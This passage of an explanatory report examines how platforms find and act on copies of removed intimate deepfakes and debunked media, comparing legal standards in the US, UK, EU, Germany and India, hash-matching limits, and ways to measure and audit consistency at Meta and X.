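India has focused on faster removal. Amended rules in force since 20 February 2026 cut the time for removing intimate images after a complaint, including artificially altered ones, from 24 hours to two. For content that a court or the government has ordered removed, the limit fell from 36 hours to three. The deadlines start with a complaint or an order and don't depend on any definition of a copy, so a victim may get a fast response about one post and still have to find further copies herself.

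### One cropped deepfake under each standard

Suppose a platform has removed an intimate deepfake picture of a woman after a valid report. A week later, another user crops away half of it and posts the rest, which is still recognisable and sexual, with a new joke as the caption. The woman hasn't seen or reported this version.

| Standard | Does the platform have to find the new version by itself? |
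|---|---|
| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Probably not, because a half-size crop isn't an identical copy |
| Ofcom's measures | It has to search, but a properly configured system may miss it |
| *Glawischnig-Piesczek* | Only if a court order covers equivalent content |
| Frankfurt ruling | Yes, if the crop and the joke leave the meaning unchanged |
| *Russmedia* | It has to check the post before publication, if the post is an advertisement on a marketplace |
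| India's 2026 rules | The two-hour limit starts only when someone complains |

The table is an interpretation of the rules, since no court has decided this exact case. The legal duties also don't closely match what hash-matching can detect. PDQ would find many recompressed and resized copies that the American wording may not cover, but it would almost certainly miss this crop, which the Frankfurt court expected Meta to find. To meet the German standard, a platform would need a learned descriptor such as SSCD and would have to accept either more false matches or more work for moderators.

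The caption matters only under some of the standards. The American duty and Ofcom's measures apply to the picture, so a new joke in the caption doesn't affect either. A German court would ask whether the joke changed the message. That test suits the doctor's advertisements, where the harm came from what the videos made people believe. It suits intimate images poorly because, as the Oversight Board reasoned, exposure causes the harm whatever the caption says.

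If a user typed a woman's name into an AI service and generated a new picture of her, no duty to find copies would apply to it. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (2025) criticizes removal laws in general for leaving the work to survivors and doing nothing about the tools, which can produce new images as fast as anyone takes the old ones down.

### Remove first or review first

Critics of fast removal duties worry most that platforms will act on doubtful reports. A company may face a penalty of $53,088 for wrongly leaving a picture up, but PolicyRisk's summary explains that the Act imposes no liability for wrongly removing one in good faith. If a platform thought there was even a 1% chance that refusing a request would lead to a penalty, the expected cost would be about $531, more than almost any single post earns. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil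 liberties group, told CyberScoop that the fines give platforms a strong incentive to "take anything that comes down the complaint line".

Hash-matching can spread such a mistake, as it did with the Colombian cartoon. Someone who objects to a lawful picture, perhaps a news photograph of a topless protest, could report it as intimate and non-consensual. If the platform then shared the hash, other services could remove their copies too.

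Survivors have seen over-removal as well. Qiwei and colleagues recount that Tumblr responded to a 2018 law against online sex trafficking by removing all nude content. The ban finally took down the pictures of the woman who had spent years trying to get them off Tumblr, but it also removed consensual pictures, which she and several other participants valued being able to share.

Victims argue for speed because people can save and repost a picture while a moderator considers it, and no later decision can retrieve those copies. The same woman argued that a platform should take down a reported picture while it reviews the report. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, welcomed Ofcom's measures because they can stop pictures before they circulate. Others think victims would still have to do too much under the measures. In STV News' *Ofcom's push to tackle intimate image abuse falls short,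 survivors say*, a campaigner described traumatised women who have to search for images of themselves and then go through another long process each time they find one.

For intimate images, victims have the stronger argument for hiding a match at once, because hiding a lawful picture for a day usually does little harm and the platform can restore it. But this doesn't justify skipping the review. Ofcom takes a similar position in its guidance. It accepts less human review where review would delay removal and the provider has good reason to trust its matches, and expects more where the hashes are unverified or the matching is loose. It also tells providers to consider how quickly they could reverse a mistake.

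False reports need a separate safeguard. One survivor interviewed proposed that people sign a statement that they are in the picture and did not consent to its publication, and that the person who posted it then get a chance to reply. The American law requires the signed statement, but its 48-hour limit leaves little time for a reply. A platform could hear the reply after removing the post and restore it if the report was false.

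If one platform decides that a picture on a shared hash list is lawful, the others may keep removing it until someone deletes the hash, and StopNCII's staff don't delete hashes on request. Ofcom's rule on wrong hashes would help if providers followed it for every database they use. Until they do, a person whose lawful picture is on a shared list may have to appeal to each member platform separately.

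## How consistency can be defined, measured and promised

Without some measure of the results, regulators can't tell whether a platform has made "reasonable efforts" to find copies, and users can't tell whether it applies its decisions evenly. Coverage, error share, delay and correction rate together capture most of what people mean by consistency.

### Four measures

Coverage is the share of copies that the platform has acted on. An auditor can measure it by posts or by views. When Meta labelled three of the four known posts containing the Kurdish election audio, it covered 75% of the posts and about 88% of the views. The share of posts shows whether uploaders got equal treatment, while the share of views gives a better idea of how many people saw a label. Even so, 88% is too high because some people probably listened before the labels appeared.

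The error share is the proportion of matched posts that the platform treated wrongly. It includes unrelated files that matched by accident, and true copies that should have been exempt because of their context, such as a news report that the platform deleted for showing a fake. The share rises when true copies become rare, even if the software doesn't change.

Delay is the time a platform takes to act on a copy, counted from the verdict for copies already online and from upload for later ones. An average over only the copies the software found can mislead. If the software labels 400 of 1,000 copies within an hour and never finds the rest, the median delay for labelled copies is under an hour, although 600 copies stay unlabelled. The share of all copies acted on within an hour, a day and a week is a better measure.

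The correction rate is the share of affected posts that a platform corrects after reversing a decision. A platform with good records can calculate this figure exactly, but outsiders often can't. For example, they can't check it for the Colombian police cartoon because Meta kept the total number of removals secret.

A platform's coverage and error share are useful only if both are measured over the same period and at the same matching threshold. Otherwise the platform could report coverage at a loose threshold and error share at a strict one.

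### Estimating the copies nobody found

Coverage is the hardest of the four to measure because the total number of copies includes those the software missed. A platform's logs may show that it labelled 600 copies of the fabricated mayor video, but not whether 650 or 6,000 exist.

Random sampling can show how common misinformation is, but it would rarely find a particular video. For Science Feedback's *SIMODS Report 2* (2026), researchers collected about 3.3 million posts from six platforms in October 2025. Fact-checkers then assessed a random sample of 500 posts for each platform in each of four EU countries, with the sampling favouring posts with many views. If the mayor video accounted for one in 100,000 views, a sample of 500 would have about a one in 200 chance of containing it.

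A platform can better estimate how many copies it misses by sampling posts that fall just outside its matching threshold. If moderators check a random 500 of 50,000 such posts and find ten copies, the whole group probably contains about 1,000. This method still misses large crops and picture-in-picture copies, which may fall far outside the threshold.

Comparing two separate searches gives a rough estimate of the total number of copies. If users report 100 copies and the software had already found 60 of them, it may have found about 60% of all copies. But the reported copies may not be typical, because people in a private group who believe the video, for example, may never report it.

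When a platform makes its own test copies, it knows how many there are to find. It can edit files from its hash list, run them through its upload system without publishing them, and count the matches. If it finds 60 of 100 copies made from different originals, the true match rate for those edits is probably between 50% and 69%. Showing that errors are rare takes far more tests. Kazempourradi and colleagues calculate that a detector would have to examine 3,688 independent files without a false alarm before its 95% confidence interval excluded a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand.

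Seeding measures how well the software handles each edit, but a platform needs a sample of real copies to measure how often users make that edit.

Outside auditors can also post test copies, but posting a harmful fake would spread it. They can more easily search for existing copies and count how many are labeled. This doesn't work for removals, because a search finds only the copies that are still up, so auditors can't tell how many the platform took down.

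### A thousand invented copies

The next example shows why a platform also needs to know how people have altered the copies. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose 1,000 copies of the mayor video exist. Some are plain re-uploads, some are cropped or overlaid, and some are re-voiced, with most of the speech replaced but the pictures kept. The platform labels a post automatically only if both the pictures and the sound match, because the pictures alone would also match footage of the genuine speech. The platform can choose between two matching programs, A and B.

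| | Plain re-uploads | Cropped or overlaid | Re-voiced | Found by A | Found by B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate of A | 98% | 20% | 10% | | |
| Detection rate of B | 99% | 40% | 20% | | |
| Mostly plain copies | 800 | 150 | 50 | 81.9% | 86.2% |
| Mostly altered copies | 300 | 400 | 300 | 40.4% | 51.7% |

The calculation for program A with mostly plain copies is

800 × 0.98 + 150 × 0.20 + 50 × 0.10 = 784 + 30 + 5 = 819

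Program B finds twice the share of altered copies that program A does, but switching from A to B raises coverage by only 4 percentage points when most copies are plain and 11 when most are altered. A shift from mostly plain to mostly altered copies lowers coverage by 42 points with A and 35 with B. A platform could therefore report that its coverage had doubled even if its software stayed the same and people were just editing the video less often.

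A bigger improvement in the software could matter almost as much as the mix of copies. If B found 95% of cropped and overlaid copies, it would find 73.7% of the mostly altered group, 33 points more than A. Benchmark results for still images show that such an improvement is possible for crops, which defeat PDQ but not SSCD, though overlays remain difficult for both.

An auditor who examined only unlabelled posts, the copies that the program missed, would greatly overestimate how often people alter the video. When most copies are plain, program A misses 181, of which 165 (91%) are altered, although altered copies make up only 20% of the original thousand.

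### What platforms publish

Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), filed under the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, includes figures on how widely its labels spread. In the second half of 2025, people in Europe viewed over 17 million pieces of content on Facebook that carried a label because fact-checkers had found them false. The labels drew on over 120,000 fact-checking articles, or about 140 labelled items per article. Fact-checkers could not have rated 17 million items by hand, so most of the labels must have come from software that looks for identical and nearly identical posts.

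These figures don't show coverage, because Meta gives no estimate of the copies it missed. The average also doesn't show that the labels may be spread unevenly, and one famous hoax could account for a large share of them. The total includes articles and text-only posts as well as pictures and videos, and several fact-checks can support one label. A column for items that fact-checkers reviewed themselves would help show how many labels came from matching, but it contains a zero for every country.

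The report also contains at least one apparent mix-up. One table lists over 450,000 labelled items for Ireland and over 37,000 for Iceland, and another has the two numbers swapped.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. According to the European Commission, Meta reported over 40 million labelled items on Facebook in 2023. The later figure could be lower because fewer hoaxes spread, because fact-checkers covered fewer of them or because the software missed more copies. Meta says it is keeping its European practices under review as it introduces Community Notes elsewhere, so it may not publish comparable figures for much longer.

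Meta also reports how often people started to share a labelled post but then didn't. The rate ranged from 28.7% in Romania to 62.4% in Portugal, leaving out tiny Liechtenstein. Meta gives no comparison with unlabelled posts, so it is unclear how many of these people would have stopped anyway.

The closest figure for wrongly treated posts is "enforcement precision", which Meta first published worldwide in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It measures mistakes across Meta's enforcement in general, so a high error rate in hash-matching could be hidden among millions of other decisions.

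X relies on Community Notes, which users write. A note appears on a post once raters with different viewpoints find it helpful. Since 2023, contributors have been able to mark a note as being about an image, and X then shows it on other posts with the same image. Social Media Today reported that X later extended this to video. TechYes' *X twitter community notes video fact checking* says that X displays the number of matching images for each note. That number leaves out every copy that the software failed to match. According to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, X said that matching would "err on the side of precision" and so would miss some images that look like matches to a person.

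This design could make corrections easier. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains that X keeps recalculating each note's status as new ratings arrive, so a note already on display can stop being shown. If every matching post shows the same note, one change of status should remove it from all of them, whereas a platform that stores a separate label on each post has to find and correct every one. However, X's count of matches doesn't show how reliably corrections reach the matching posts.

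### Outside audits

In late 2023, ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, and Columbia University's Tow Center followed one AI-generated image across X. It showed a man with five children among rubble, and users posted it as a picture of the war in Gaza. Community Notes about the image appeared thousands of times. But the journalists found 22 posts of it by verified accounts, and only seven had a note.

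Both numbers can be right, because even a large count of notes doesn't measure how many posts lack one. Seven out of 22 is 32%, but with a random sample that small, the true coverage for verified accounts could be from about 16% to 53%. The 22 posts were not a random sample, and ordinary accounts may have had different results. The head of Community Notes, Keith Coleman, replied that the many automatic matches showed the system was working, and that it favoured "high precision" to avoid matching media that differed meaningfully.

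The investigation also found that, across all the debunked posts with notes, the median time before a note appeared fell from seven hours to just over five in early November 2023. Notes sometimes appeared almost at once because the image or video had already appeared on X, which shows how much time matching can save after the first verdict. Overall, the posts with notes had about five times as many views as the notes, although the journalists warn that the figures considerably undercount views of notes.

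X has had three years to improve its matching since then, but the main audits from 2025 and 2026 tested whether platforms can recognise AI content, not whether they apply a verdict on one copy to other copies. The audits are still good examples of seeding. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, put 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms, which labelled 169 of them. IPTC (2026) reports that when Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's models, but significant gaps remained elsewhere.

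In September 2026, Indicator checked posts that the news agency AFP's American bureau had debunked since April 2025. It found Community Notes on 3.0% of those on Instagram and 20.5% of those on X. Meta replied that its system is newer than X's, and that it now labels twice as many American posts a day with notes as it did under its old fact-checking programme. Indicator's findings and Meta's claim about labels can both be true, since users may write notes about posts that AFP doesn't check. A missing note may mean that nobody wrote one, so Indicator's percentages don't measure how well the platforms match copies.

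An audit of consistency would have to start with an item the platform had already judged. The auditors could then search for its copies, record how each one differed from the original, and check again after an hour, a day and a week. To check removals, they would need access to the platform's records.

### What a platform can promise

A platform that knows its results can promise several things, which differ in how much they cover and how easily someone can check them.

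| Promise | What it covers | How to check it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee for identical files | Files with the same bytes | Upload a listed file again | Any re-encoded copy |
| Tested rate for listed edits | Named edits, such as compression or a small caption | Repeat the test | Other edits, and how common each edit is |
| Certificate | Pixel changes too small to see | Check the calculation | Crops, rotations, video and sound |
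| Duty of effort | The platform's procedures | Inspect its records | How many copies get through |

The guarantee for identical files should rest on an exact hash, because different computers can produce slightly different images from the same file. Kazempourradi and colleagues decoded watermarked files on two kinds of processor. The decoded video frames were identical, but the computers converted the colours differently, which changed one or two of the 256 watermark bits in two of 13 files. A perceptual hash usually tolerates such small differences, but not always, so it can't support a guarantee.

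The word "identical" also needs a definition, because most users would probably consider a compressed copy identical. Meta's commitment to label "all identical instances" of manipulated media, quoted in the Oversight Board's *Identify and Label AI-Manipulated Audio and Video At-Scale*, needs the same definition. A promise should list its exceptions, such as posts that share the media to debunk it.

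Users learn more from a tested rate. A platform could say, for example, that it finds at least 95% of compressed and resized copies of listed pictures, and give the false-match rate, the length of the list and the date of the test. It should repeat the test whenever it changes its software or its list grows substantially. It should not claim that it "finds 95% of copies", because the share of all copies it finds depends on how many people crop the picture.

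A certificate gives mathematical certainty, but the known certificates for still images cover so little that they would hardly affect what users see. They are more useful to engineers comparing defences.

A duty of effort can cover edits that nobody thought to test. When a new kind of screen recording starts getting through, the platform has to respond, whereas a fixed list of edits would not require it to. But a platform can follow sensible procedures and still miss most copies. The duty is easier to enforce if it includes specific tasks, such as running seeded tests every six months, sampling posts just outside the threshold and publishing all four measures with their margins of error.
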